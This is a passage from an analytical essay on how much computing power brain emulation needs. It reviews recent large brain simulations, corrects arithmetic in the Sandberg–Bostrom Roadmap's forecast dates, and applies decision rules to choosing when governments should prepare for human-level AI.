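Counting operations gives a much lower estimate for a model this simple. Each neuron's six Hodgkin–Huxley compartments take about 7 × 10^6 FLOP/s, and its 500 synapses, at ten operations per update, take 5 × 10^7. The total is about 6 × 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron, but the run used about 50 times as much.

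Most of the difference probably arises because the figures of 3 × 10^20 and 6 × 10^21 are based on nominal capacity, the speed a machine would reach if all its arithmetic units were busy all the time. Machines almost never reach that speed, so the figures describe the size of machine needed, not the number of operations the model performs.

### The largest recent runs

Later machines have run far larger networks, though usually with simpler neurons.

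| Simulation | Neuron model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Seconds per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Gene, 2006 | Six compartments | 22 million | 11 billion | 11.5 TFLOP/s nominal | 5,942 |
| Human cerebellum, K computer | Integrate-and-fire | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 578 |
| Digital Twin Brain, Fudan University | Integrate-and-fire | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
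| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | Many compartments | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | Not stated |
| CerebroSim, LineShine | Integrate-and-fire | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | Not stated |

A node is one of the many linked computers that make up a supercomputer.

Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues simulated the cerebellum on Japan's K computer, which had a nominal capacity of 11.3 PFLOP/s, or 1.13 × 10^16 FLOP/s. By the same arithmetic as for Blue Gene, running the simulation in real time would have taken about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 1.2 million per synapse. A brain with 10^15 synapses would need about 10^21 FLOP/s. In theory, that is enough to run a compartment model of the whole brain, but at this simulation's rate per synapse it would run only simple spiking neurons. Inferring the level of biological detail from the size of the machine can therefore be wrong by a factor of a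 hundred.

Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai built the Digital Twin Brain, which has as many neurons as a human brain. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), they report that simulating one second took 65 seconds when the neurons fired seven times a second on average. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the simulation ran up to almost 119 times slower than real time in tests at rates of up to 30 spikes a second. If speed had increased in proportion to the number of GPUs, running in real time at seven spikes a second would have taken about 910,000 GPUs.

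The model averaged about 560 synapses per neuron, at most about half the number in a real brain and perhaps only a twentieth. It also saved memory by not storing each synapse individually, as Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. That is reasonable in a test of scale, but an emulation of a particular person would have to store the synapses that distinguish that person's brain from others.

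The mouse cortex simulation is the most biologically detailed of the recent runs. The Allen Institute and Tokyo's University of Electro-Communications announced it in November 2025 in a joint release, *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (Allen Institute). Each neuron has a realistic branching shape divided into many compartments, and the simulation tracks ion flow and voltage in each compartment. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) describes 86 connected brain regions in its edited version of the release but gives no running speed.

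The simulation performed an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 operations a second, or about 8 × 10^8 for each neuron. A human brain with 10^11 such neurons would take about 8 × 10^19 operations a second if the mouse simulation ran in real time, and proportionally more if it ran slower. The mouse simulation's figure counts operations the machine carried out, unlike the Blue Gene figures.

The largest simulation by number of synapses is CerebroSim, which Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe in *CerebroSim: Scalable Whole-Brain Simulator at 100-Trillion-Synapse Scale on the LineShine Supercomputer*. The main computation took a little under 50 minutes, but they don't state how much brain activity it covered, so readers can't calculate how much slower than real time it ran. The synapses were static because Feng and colleagues thought too little was known about plasticity to model it across a whole brain.

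### The plan for JUPITER

Researchers at Germany's Jülich Research Centre want to simulate a network the size of the human cortex on JUPITER, a European supercomputer with thousands of GPUs. Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that they have already shown that JUPITER could run a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. The paper by Golosio and colleagues, several of whom work at Jülich, supports a weaker claim, because the figures for JUPITER are an extrapolation. Their largest simulation had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses and ran on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian machine.

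To estimate what larger networks would need, the team ran only four of the thousands of processes that would share the work. Each built its own part of the network as though the rest were running too. This shows how much memory a GPU would need and how long the network would take to build, but not how fast it would run, because the four processes simulated no activity.

The planned network would also be smaller than a real cortex. Golosio and colleagues describe 3.5 × 10^13 connections as about a tenth of the cortex's total, so the network's 10^14 would be less than a third. The network would also leave out the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons.

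### Why the processors wait

Brain simulations need a lot of memory relative to the arithmetic they do. The H100 GPU performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second and has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. By the report's estimates, 5 to 10 H100s could do the arithmetic for a mouse brain, but holding the model in memory would take 13 to 25. A human brain would need about 10,000 for the arithmetic and 13,000 to 38,000 for the memory. The Colossus cluster built by the AI company xAI had 100,000 in 2024, in theory enough for both.

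Memory also limited the actual runs. On Fudan's cluster, the memory of each GPU determined how many neurons it could simulate. CerebroSim's full model needed the memory of at least 4,608 nodes, about 2.7 petabytes in total. A team with too few processors can accept a slower simulation, but one with too little memory has to shrink the model or move some of it to slower storage. Golosio and colleagues tested moving part of the data from GPU memory to CPU memory, which makes room for larger networks but slows building and running them.

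Even when a model fits in memory, the memory may not deliver data fast enough. A LineShine node can perform about 120 trillion operations a second, but its fastest memory supplies about 8 trillion bytes a second. A program must therefore do 15 operations on every byte to keep the processors fully busy. To deliver a spike to one synapse, the program looks up the synapse's target neuron, strength and delay, which might take 12 bytes, and then does perhaps two operations. At that rate the processors would work at about 1% of capacity.

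This is only a rough illustration, but CerebroSim's measured performance was very similar. It sustained 24.4 PFLOP/s, or 1.1% of its nodes' combined rating of about 2,200 PFLOP/s. The mouse cortex simulation reached at most about 2% of the rating of the Fugaku nodes it used, although its neurons were far more detailed. If the Blue Gene run was equally inefficient, that would explain why it needed 50 times the capacity predicted by counting operations.

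A best-case estimate in FLOP/s can understate the machine required by a factor of 50 to 100 if the machine works at only 1% to 2% of its nominal rating. At that efficiency, a human brain model that performs 10^19 operations a second needs a nominal capacity of 5 × 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s to run in real time. Colossus's nominal rating in 2024 was high enough to run such a model ten times faster than a living brain, but at 1% to 2% efficiency it would have run the model five to ten times slower than a living brain.

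Communication between chips causes further delays. A neuron's targets may be spread over thousands of nodes, and every spike must reach them at the right moment. In CerebroSim, each process sent spikes to about 19,000 others on average, in messages of about 357 bytes. Network links reach full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes, so sending these messages separately would use only about 4% of the links' capacity.

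Communication also limits how much a larger machine helps. When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain, speed rose almost in proportion to the number of nodes from 2,304 to 9,216, with an efficiency of 93%. At 18,432 nodes the efficiency fell to 71%, because each node had less computing to do while it waited for messages. In *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), the Fudan team likewise attributes the limits on the size and speed of human-scale simulations to memory and communication, not computation.

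The gap between how fast computers process data and how fast they move it has widened. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, processing speed grows about 240-fold in a decade, memory bandwidth about 10-fold, and bandwidth between chips about 5-fold. Forecasts based on the price of FLOP/s therefore track the part of the machine that has improved most.

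Networking can also be a large part of the cost. In a talk summarised by the Foresight Institute, Michael Andregg priced networking equipment at $10 per gigabit per second. At that price, connecting the LineShine nodes that ran CerebroSim would cost about $300 million. Andregg has a commercial interest in the problem because he co-founded a company that develops optical computers, but he also thinks brain emulation may be easier than people assume if a circuit-level model is enough.

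### Better code

Present-day simulations may also overstate the computing power that brain models need. AI companies have spent a decade learning to spread one program over thousands of chips, while most computational neuroscientists work with one GPU or a small cluster. Their code is much less optimised, so the same models may be able to run with far less computing power.

Better communication alone made the whole CerebroSim simulation run 59% to 262% faster than it did with standard communication software. In a brain, signals take time to travel along nerve fibres, so a simulation doesn't have to deliver most spikes immediately. Feng and colleagues used these delays to bundle small messages together and send them while the processors were busy with other work.

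Other improvements speed up only part of the work. Golosio and colleagues reduced the time needed to build a model of 32 areas of macaque cortex from 686 seconds to 56, using the same 32 GPUs. The time needed to run the model hardly changed, at about 15 seconds for each simulated second.

Some ways of saving memory in these tests would not work in an emulation. Feng and colleagues avoided storing synapses by regenerating them from a random seed whenever a neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the brain model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. But regeneration requires connections that follow a random rule and never change. A scanned brain has particular connections that no seed would reproduce, and an emulation that learns must store the changes to each synapse. An emulation could therefore need several times as much memory as the most memory-efficient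 simulation of a random network.

A more general way to reduce computation is to update a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If a synapse receives one spike a second, a program that updates it every 0.1 milliseconds does 10,000 updates a second when one might be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this event-driven approach could reduce the computing needed for a whole brain by several orders of magnitude, even if the neurons still need constant updates. But CerebroSim already processes only the synapses that spikes activate, so its computing requirements already reflect much of this reduction. The reduction is also smaller when many neurons fire often, because the program then has to track a huge number of events.

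### Specialised chips

Neuromorphic chips, designed to resemble networks of neurons, combine event-driven updates with memory close to the processors. IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip has a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Intel's Hala Point system at Sandia National Laboratories has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such systems would match the human brain's neuron count, but matching its synapses would take about 780 systems if the brain has 10^14 and 7,800 if it has 10^15. Communication between hundreds of systems would again be a problem.

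*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a system called neuroAIx, which used specialised hardware to run a model of a cortical microcircuit 20 times faster than real time. A microcircuit covers less than a square millimetre of cortex, so its spikes have far less distance to travel than those in a brain-sized model. The result shows that spiking neurons can be simulated without the slowdowns seen in the largest runs, but it doesn't show that a human-scale model could run as fast.

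Specialised chips would help much less if an emulation needed detailed neurons. Most of their savings come from doing nothing between spikes, which suits integrate-and-fire units with fixed synapses. The voltage in a Hodgkin–Huxley compartment changes continuously, so a chip has to keep updating it whether or not a spike arrives. Better hardware could therefore make emulations at the low estimates much cheaper to run, while those at the high estimates would remain almost as expensive.

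## How compute estimates turn into dates

To turn a compute estimate into a date, a forecaster needs a budget and a rate at which computing gets cheaper. If the rate is steady, a higher estimate delays the date by a simple product:

years added = orders of magnitude × years per factor of ten

Sandberg and Bostrom used growth rates in computing power of a factor of ten every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for commodity computers, the ordinary machines that anyone can buy. Their metabolite model needs 10^25 FLOP/s, seven orders of magnitude more than their spiking model (10^18). That adds about 26 years for supercomputers, moving the date from 2019 to 2044, and about 45 years for commodity computers, moving it from 2042 to 2087. A mouse brain has three orders of magnitude fewer synapses than a human brain, so emulating one at the same level of detail becomes feasible 11 years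 sooner on supercomputers and 19 years sooner on commodity computers.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought exact numbers were unnecessary, because each additional order of magnitude delays the date by only about five years. That is reasonable when estimates differ by a factor of ten, but the requirements for a spiking model and a metabolite model differ by several orders of magnitude, which moves the date by decades.

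### The Roadmap's formulas

The dates come from two formulas for the FLOP/s that a dollar (at 2007 prices) buys in year t:

- Commodity computers: 2.33 × 10^6 × 10^(0.88 × (t − 2007) / 5.6)
- Supercomputers: 1.026 × 10^7 × 10^((t − 2008) / 3.7)

In the first formula, 5.6 is the number of years it took for a dollar to buy ten times as many instructions per second. The 0.88 allows for floating-point speed growing a little more slowly than instruction speed, and 5.6 / 0.88 gives the 6.4 years above. The second formula starts from Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, which performed about 10^15 FLOP/s and cost about $100 million.

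Both columns of dates are meant to show when $1 million will buy enough computing power. The last column is a recalculation from the second formula and is not a published correction.

| Level | FLOP/s as printed | Commodity date | Supercomputer date | Supercomputer date, recalculated for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
| Spiking model | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
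| Compartment model | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| Metabolites | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |
| Proteins | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 | 2056 |
| Location of complexes | 10^30 | 2119 | 2063 | 2070 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 | 2118 |

The commodity dates come from the formula. In 2007, $1 million bought 2.33 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The spiking model needs 5.6 orders of magnitude more. That increase takes almost 36 years, so the date is late 2042.

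The supercomputer dates are about seven years too early for the stated budget of $1 million. By the second formula, that budget bought about 10^13 FLOP/s in 2008. The spiking model needs 10^18 FLOP/s, and an increase of five orders of magnitude takes 18.5 years, so the model becomes affordable in 2026. The listed date of 2019 requires starting from 10^15 FLOP/s, the speed of the entire Roadrunner supercomputer. Every date in the column fits a budget of $100 million, so it seems that Sandberg and Bostrom forgot to scale the machine down to their stated budget.

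Their instructions for larger budgets make the slip easier to see. For a project that spends $1 billion, they subtract 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates, which would mean that a billion-dollar machine reached 10^18 FLOP/s in 2008. At Roadrunner's price, $1 billion bought only 10^16 FLOP/s that year.

Their main conclusion, that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if a compartment model is enough, still holds after the correction at supercomputer prices, which give a date of 2041. At commodity prices it holds only for a billion-dollar project, which would reach the required computing power in 2049. Using 10^21 FLOP/s for the compartment model, the figure that corrects their arithmetic, would make each of these dates earlier by the time it takes the price of computing to fall by another factor of ten.

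The rate of progress is as uncertain as much of the biology. Sandberg and Bostrom give a 95% range of 3.5 to 8.7 years for the 5.6-year figure in the commodity formula. With the same assumptions about neurons, the two ends of that range give dates of 2045 and 2102 for a 10^22 FLOP/s machine, a difference of 57 years.

### Memory dates mistaken for processing dates

The Roadmap has a separate table of dates for memory. It assumes that the amount of memory a dollar buys grows tenfold every 4.8 years. At that rate, $1 million would buy enough memory for the spiking and compartment models in 2019, the metabolite model in 2029 and the protein model in 2034.

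In an online discussion of brain emulation, one summary of the Roadmap mixed up its memory and processing tables. It said that the computing capacity would be ready by 2019 for a spiking model and by 2029 for a model with metabolites. Another reader pointed out that 2029 is the date for memory, and that the processing date is 2044 even at supercomputer rates. The mistake is easy to make because both tables give 2019 for the spiking model, so the first date looked right.

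An emulation needs both memory and processing, so it becomes feasible only at the later of the two dates. Using the memory date of 2029 for metabolites makes the extra wait for the finer model seem to be ten years, but it is 25 or 45 years in the processing table.

### What $1 million buys in 2026

Enough time has passed to compare the formulas with real prices. For 2026, the commodity formula predicts 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s per $1 million, and the supercomputer formula predicts 7.5 × 10^17, over 300 times more.

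Comparisons between compute estimates and available hardware depend on numerical precision. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven decimal digits, and notes that newer chips are often faster in less precise formats. Most AI software runs on 16-bit or smaller numbers, which may be too imprecise for a brain model.

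El Capitan has the best-documented price of any supercomputer. It performs 1.809 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), and its contract was worth $600 million, according to the US Department of Energy's *DOE's NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (2019). Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of Nvidia's H100 at $26,000 and calculates how much performance an average dollar bought across 24 kinds of AI chip.

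| | Precision | FLOP/s per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap's commodity formula for 2026 | Not stated | 2.3 × 10^15 |
| Roadmap's supercomputer formula for 2026 | 64-bit | 7.5 × 10^17 |
| El Capitan, measured on a standard benchmark | 64-bit | 3.0 × 10^15 |
| H100, peak of its ordinary arithmetic units | 32-bit | 2.6 × 10^15 |
| H100, peak | 16-bit | 3.8 × 10^16 |
| Average AI chip sold in late 2025, peak | 16-bit | 8.8 × 10^16 |

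At 64-bit and 32-bit precision, the cautious formula was almost exactly right, and the optimistic one was about 250 times too high. At 16-bit precision, the actual figure was nearly 40 times the cautious prediction and about a ninth of the optimistic one. Adjusting for inflation since 2007 would raise the actual figures by roughly half, which would not change these conclusions. The chip prices exclude the rest of the server, the network and the building, so a complete machine provides less computing power per dollar than the last three rows suggest.

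The supercomputer formula failed because supercomputer progress slowed from a tenfold increase every 3.7 years to one every 5.4 years. The record speed rose about 2,100-fold in the 18 years from Roadrunner to LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the 2026 rankings at 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

Machines further down the list fell further short of the predictions. Sandberg and Bostrom's third formula is for the world's 500th fastest supercomputer, which they expected a brain emulation project to get access to with little trouble. It starts from about 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 2008 (correcting the printed unit, which is too small by a factor of a million) and grows tenfold every 3.92 years, so it predicts about 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s for 2026. The actual 500th machine performs 2.857 × 10^15 FLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The prediction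 was more than 100 times too high, because performance actually took about seven years to grow tenfold.

AI companies' demand for hardware explains part of the recent slowdown. Only 27 new machines joined the Top500 list in November 2026, the fewest since it began in 1993, and ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that AI companies are buying up memory and other components. But growth has been slower for 18 years and the shortage is only a few years old, so it can't be the main cause.

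### Current rates

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, or tenfold every 5.8 years. This is towards the slow end of the Roadmap's range. If this rate continues, $1 million will buy 10^18 16-bit FLOP/s in about 2032, 10^22 in 2055 and 10^25 in 2072. Each date falls between the Roadmap's commodity date and the recalculated supercomputer date.

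The 49% yearly growth rate comes from only twelve quarters, and growth was uneven. Performance per dollar hardly rose until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's 90% range for the yearly rate is 36% to 66%, or 4.5 to 7.5 years per factor of ten. In an earlier study of graphics chips over a longer period, Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for chips popular in AI research and every 2.95 years for the fastest chips, or 7 to 10 years per factor of ten. Extrapolating from the last three years therefore means extrapolating from a period of unusually fast growth.

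### What the largest cluster could run

The biggest AI clusters have grown much faster than prices have fallen. The largest known site in November 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so the site's nominal rating is about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

The following figures are that rating divided by the computing power each brain model needs, using the corrected totals for levels 4 to 6. The last column assumes 1% to 2% of nominal speed, which is what large brain simulations have achieved.

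| Level | FLOP/s | Brains in real time at the nominal rating | Brains in real time at 1% to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 10^15 | 1.5 million | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Spiking model | 10^19 | 150 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Compartment model | 10^21 | 1.5 | 0.015 to 0.03 |
| Metabolites | 10^24 | 0.0015 | 0.000015 to 0.00003 |

A leading cluster could therefore run a spiking model of a whole human brain at normal speed, even if it spent nearly all its time waiting for data. With nearly perfect code, it might just run a compartment model at normal speed too, but otherwise that model would run 33 to 67 times slower than a living brain. The cluster could not run a model that includes metabolites at any useful speed, and such a model would not fit in its fast memory either.

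At the printed figure of 10^22 FLOP/s, instead of the corrected 10^21, the compartment model would need more computing power than any single site has. ITPro reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI counted 15.8 million H100s across all the large AI data centres it tracks, or about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Together, those data centres could just run one such brain, if the distances between them didn't matter.

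These are statements about computing power only. Nobody has the measurements that would turn any of these models into an emulation.

### Growth that comes from spending

A cluster can get faster because each dollar buys more or because its owner spends more dollars. On a logarithmic scale the two simply add up:

orders of magnitude per year = log10(yearly growth in spending) + log10(yearly growth in performance per dollar)

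If spending doubles every year and performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, the cluster's computing power grows by 0.30 + 0.17 = 0.47 orders of magnitude a year, or tenfold in just over two years. If spending stays level, it grows by only 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, and a tenfold increase takes 5.8 years.

Higher spending accounted for about three-quarters of the recent growth in AI supercomputer performance, measured in orders of magnitude. Between 2019 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year while the cost of their hardware doubled each year. Performance per dollar therefore improved by only 25% a year.

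The pace has since increased. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown tenfold in less than two years. At that rate, a single site would reach 10^24 FLOP/s, enough in theory for the metabolite model, in about 2032. If spending on the largest site stopped growing today, a site would reach that level in about 2043. Both dates use the same biological estimate, so the eleven-year difference comes entirely from the assumption about investment.

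Spending can't double every year for long. Epoch AI calculates that, if current trends continue, the leading machine of 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and need 9 gigawatts of power. If that cost were $200 billion and kept doubling every year, it would reach $6.4 trillion in 2035 and about $100 trillion in 2039, close to what the world economy now produces in a year.

In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic's building plans, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Known plans still suggest that growth will slow somewhat. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about two and a half times that of Colossus 2. Unless a larger, unannounced site is completed first, the capacity of the largest site would double about every eleven months.

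When spending levels off, the capacity already built remains, but each further tenfold increase takes about three times as long as it did during the boom. Extending the trend from the boom years therefore gives dates that are far too early if the estimate of the computing power needed to emulate a brain is high. The error grows with the estimate, because more of the growth has to happen after the boom ends.

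A forecast for brain emulation should start from what an emulation project could spend, and treat the size of the largest cluster as a limit on the computing power it might use, because AI companies are building these clusters for their own purposes. Zanichelli and colleagues put worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. At late-2025 prices, the chips in a cluster like Colossus 2 would cost about $17 billion, or 34 years of that funding. An emulation project could still rent part of a cluster for a while, or find a rich sponsor.

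Performance per dollar will stop growing at some point too. The Roadmap's dates for its most detailed levels of emulation assume steady exponential progress for a century or more, even though its appendix cites a 2004 study in which Erik DeBenedictis expected heat to become the main obstacle after another 10 to 20 years. Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. A machine that erased one bit for each of 10^30 operations a second would therefore need at least 3 gigawatts at room temperature, and real floating-point operations erase many more bits. Even if the machine cost only $1 million, as the Roadmap's last dates assume, its electricity would cost over $1 billion a year at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle escape this limit, but no one has built one that could do such work. For estimates of 10^30 operations a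 second or more, "never, with this kind of computer" is therefore more accurate than any year.

### Whether computing power sets the date

Emulating a brain requires a brain scan, enough neuroscience, and a powerful enough computer, so an error in the compute estimate changes the date only if the computer is the last of the three to become available.

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom named two likely obstacles to brain emulation, the computing power for real-time simulation and the money for large automated scanning facilities. Zanichelli and colleagues now conclude that the main barrier to better brain models is a lack of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. No one has yet recorded the activity of a whole brain at single-cell resolution, even in a worm or a fly.

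Data collection also improves more slowly than computing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the capacity to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, or tenfold every 14 years. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a human has about a million times as many as a fly. If recording capacity had to grow in proportion to the number of neurons, and did so at the historical rate, going from a fly to a mouse would take almost 40 years and going from a fly to a human about 85. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because researchers may be able to record part of a brain and infer the rest, and because so few people have worked on the problem that more money could plausibly speed up progress a great deal. Zanichelli and colleagues say that everyone in the world who focuses on brain emulation would fit in one workshop room.

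The wiring diagram is a better comparison because we can put a dollar figure on it. Mapping the worm's wiring cost about $16,000 per neuron in 1986, and Zanichelli and colleagues project a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. That is a tenfold drop every ten or eleven years. At $1 per neuron, a map of the human brain would still cost $86 billion. If costs kept falling at the same rate, the map would cost $1 billion in about 2050.

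By then, at the current rate of improvement, another $1 billion would buy chips with a nominal rating of about 10^24 FLOP/s, or 1 to 2 × 10^22 in practice if brain simulations still ran at 1% to 2% of the rating. On these assumptions, the date would be the same whether an emulation needs 10^15, 10^18 or 10^21 FLOP/s, because a powerful enough computer would be available before the brain map. A requirement of 10^25 or more would still cause a delay. Between 10^22 and 10^24, whether there is a delay depends on how efficiently the code uses the chips.

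Sandberg's 2014 simulation seems to contradict this, since hardware was the last obstacle in 56% of his successful scenarios. But half his simulated projects had less than about $32 million to spend on computing, and he may have mixed up units, which would have overstated how much computing power they needed. Larger budgets or lower requirements would make hardware the last obstacle less often.

The needs for computing power, scanning and neuroscience also affect one another. If a model must include metabolites, someone has to measure them, so a high compute estimate usually implies a later scan and a longer search for the right rules. Even if an emulation needs 10^25 FLOP/s, a fast enough computer might not be the last requirement met. But more computing power can also make up for some missing data, for example by letting researchers try millions of possible values for a synapse until the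 model's activity matches a recording. Compute estimates leave out the computing needed for this fitting, so a shortage of it could delay an emulation by slowing the neuroscience, long after machines fast enough to run the finished model were on sale.

Zanichelli and colleagues think models of brains with fewer than a million neurons could be built within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. They suggest that an international coalition with at least $10 billion could model a human brain "in about a decade or more". That looks optimistic given their own estimate of about $100 billion for a human wiring diagram alone. Neither figure depends much on whether the finished model would need 10^18 or 10^22 FLOP/s.

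### Forecasts that don't need a scan

Supporters of compute estimates can reply that the figures matter more directly for forecasting when AI will match human performance. A program that only has to do the brain's tasks needs no scan or wiring diagram, so two of the three obstacles don't apply.

Computers already exceed most of Carlsmith's range for the speed needed to run such a program. A single H100 is nominally rated at 10^15 FLOP/s, and a hundred of them, at about $2.6 million, reach 10^17. The program still has to be found, which today means training it. The brain figure can affect the date of that step, because forecasts like Cotra's use it to estimate how much computing the training will take.

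Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold every 1.4 years. If the computing needed for training grows in proportion to the estimate for the brain, raising that estimate from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s delays the projected date by less than three years. Most of the growth in computing comes from higher spending, as the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Without that increase, tenfold growth would take about six and a half years, and the same change in the brain estimate would add 13 years. Larger programs also usually need more training data, which would lengthen both delays.

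## Which mistake is worse, too high or too low?

A high compute estimate is safer for an engineer deciding how powerful a machine to build, but it can leave a government unprepared when human-level AI arrives. The engineer and the government can each shift the estimate towards the error that would do them less harm. If they can put probabilities on the possible outcomes, they can calculate how far to shift it.

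### Choosing a date when one error costs more

Suppose the government must choose a date f by which to finish its preparations. If AI arrives before f, each year of the gap adds a loss of a, because society is unprepared. If AI arrives after f, each year of the gap adds a loss of b, because the government used money and attention sooner than it had to.

Let p be the probability that AI arrives before f. Moving f slightly later raises the cost at a rate of a per year if AI arrives before f, and lowers it at a rate of b per year if AI arrives after f. The average cost therefore changes at a rate of

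a × p − b × (1 − p)

When f is very early, p is close to zero and this expression is negative, so a later date is better. As f moves later, p rises. The average cost is lowest where the two terms cancel out:

p = b / (a + b)

If both errors are equally bad, p is one half and the best date is the median. If being late is nine times as bad as being early (a = 9 and b = 1), p is one tenth, so the government should be ready by the 10th percentile of its dates, when it thinks there is a 10% chance that AI has already arrived.

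The best date to prepare for can shift by decades depending on how much worse it is to be ready late than early. Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060. Given those probabilities, a government would aim to be ready by 2060 if it considered being a year late as bad as being a year early, and by 2036 or earlier if it considered being late nine times as bad. In Sandberg's simulation of brain emulation, treating lateness as three times as bad moves the best date from 2064 to 2053, counting only the scenarios in which emulation succeeds.

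If the compute requirement is the only uncertainty, the 10th percentile of forecast dates comes from the 10th percentile of compute estimates. In Carlsmith's appendix, that compute percentile is below 10^13 FLOP/s. A forecaster who enters only 10^22 FLOP/s leaves out the low estimates, which are the ones this government needs most.

When several inputs are uncertain, the forecaster should calculate the possible dates first and then take a percentile of those dates, not of each input. If the compute estimate, the budget and the price of chips are independent, the probability that all three fall in the most favourable tenth of their ranges is about one in a thousand.

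The rule also assumes that every unprepared year does the same harm. If ten such years are much more than ten times as bad as one, the best date to plan for is even earlier. The nine-to-one ratio is an unmeasured judgment about how bad each error would be. A government that sets it at 99 to one has to plan for the 1st percentile, where forecasts are least reliable.

An engineer can use the same reasoning in reverse. If each factor of ten too little compute is nine times as bad as each factor of ten too much, the best size for the machine is the 90th percentile of the compute estimates. With the first set of invented weights, that is 10^22 FLOP/s.

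But each extra factor of ten in capacity costs more than the last, because it multiplies the price by ten. With those weights, going from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP/s raises the chance of success from 80% to 95% and makes the machine 10,000 times as expensive. The extra 15 percentage points are worth the money only if a working emulation is worth almost 67,000 times the price of the smaller machine, or about $22 trillion at El Capitan's cost per FLOP/s. Even someone who mainly fears buying too little may therefore have good reason to avoid the high figure.

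### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

The percentile rule doesn't help people who can't agree on a distribution. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes 2003), a RAND study of long-term policy, argues that a plan carefully fitted to a best guess may fail when something unexpected happens. It proposes asking which actions today serve people's long-term interests, rather than what the future will be like.

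There are several ways to choose a plan without probabilities. Maximin means choosing the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret uses a plan's regret, which is how much worse it does in a possible future than the best plan available for that future, and means choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Lempert and his co-authors favour robust strategies, which do reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values.

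This example uses invented costs. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, human-level AI arrives soon. If matching a brain takes 10^22 FLOP/s, it is decades away. A government can prepare fully now, wait, or start small and expand in a hurry if human-level AI turns out to be close.

| Plan | Cost if 10^15 is enough | Cost if 10^22 is needed | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
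| Prepare fully now | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Start small | 70 | 15 | 70 | 15 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 100 | 40 |

Full preparation is the maximin choice because it never costs more than 60. The small start is the minimax regret choice because it costs 10 more than the best plan in one future and 15 more in the other. It is also the robust choice, since each of the other plans costs at least 40 more than the best plan in one of the futures.

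For this government, the high compute estimate is the best case, even though it is usually called the worst case. A forecaster who enters 10^22 operations to prepare for the worst is misapplying maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, because the highest number of operations is not the worst outcome here.

Starting small has the lowest average cost if the chance that 10^15 is enough lies between 33% and 82%. The two invented forecasters from earlier put that chance at 50% and 25%, so the first would start small and the second would wait. For the second, waiting has an average cost of 25, but starting small could still be acceptable at 28.75.

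Each rule has a weakness. Maximin considers only the worst outcome, so adding a worse one, however far-fetched, can change which plan comes out best. Minimax regret depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose someone proposes a ban on large computers that would cost 5 if 10^15 is enough and 200 if 10^22 is needed. The ban is not the best plan under any rule here, but adding it raises the small start's largest regret to 65 and leaves full preparation's at 60, so full preparation becomes the best plan under minimax regret.

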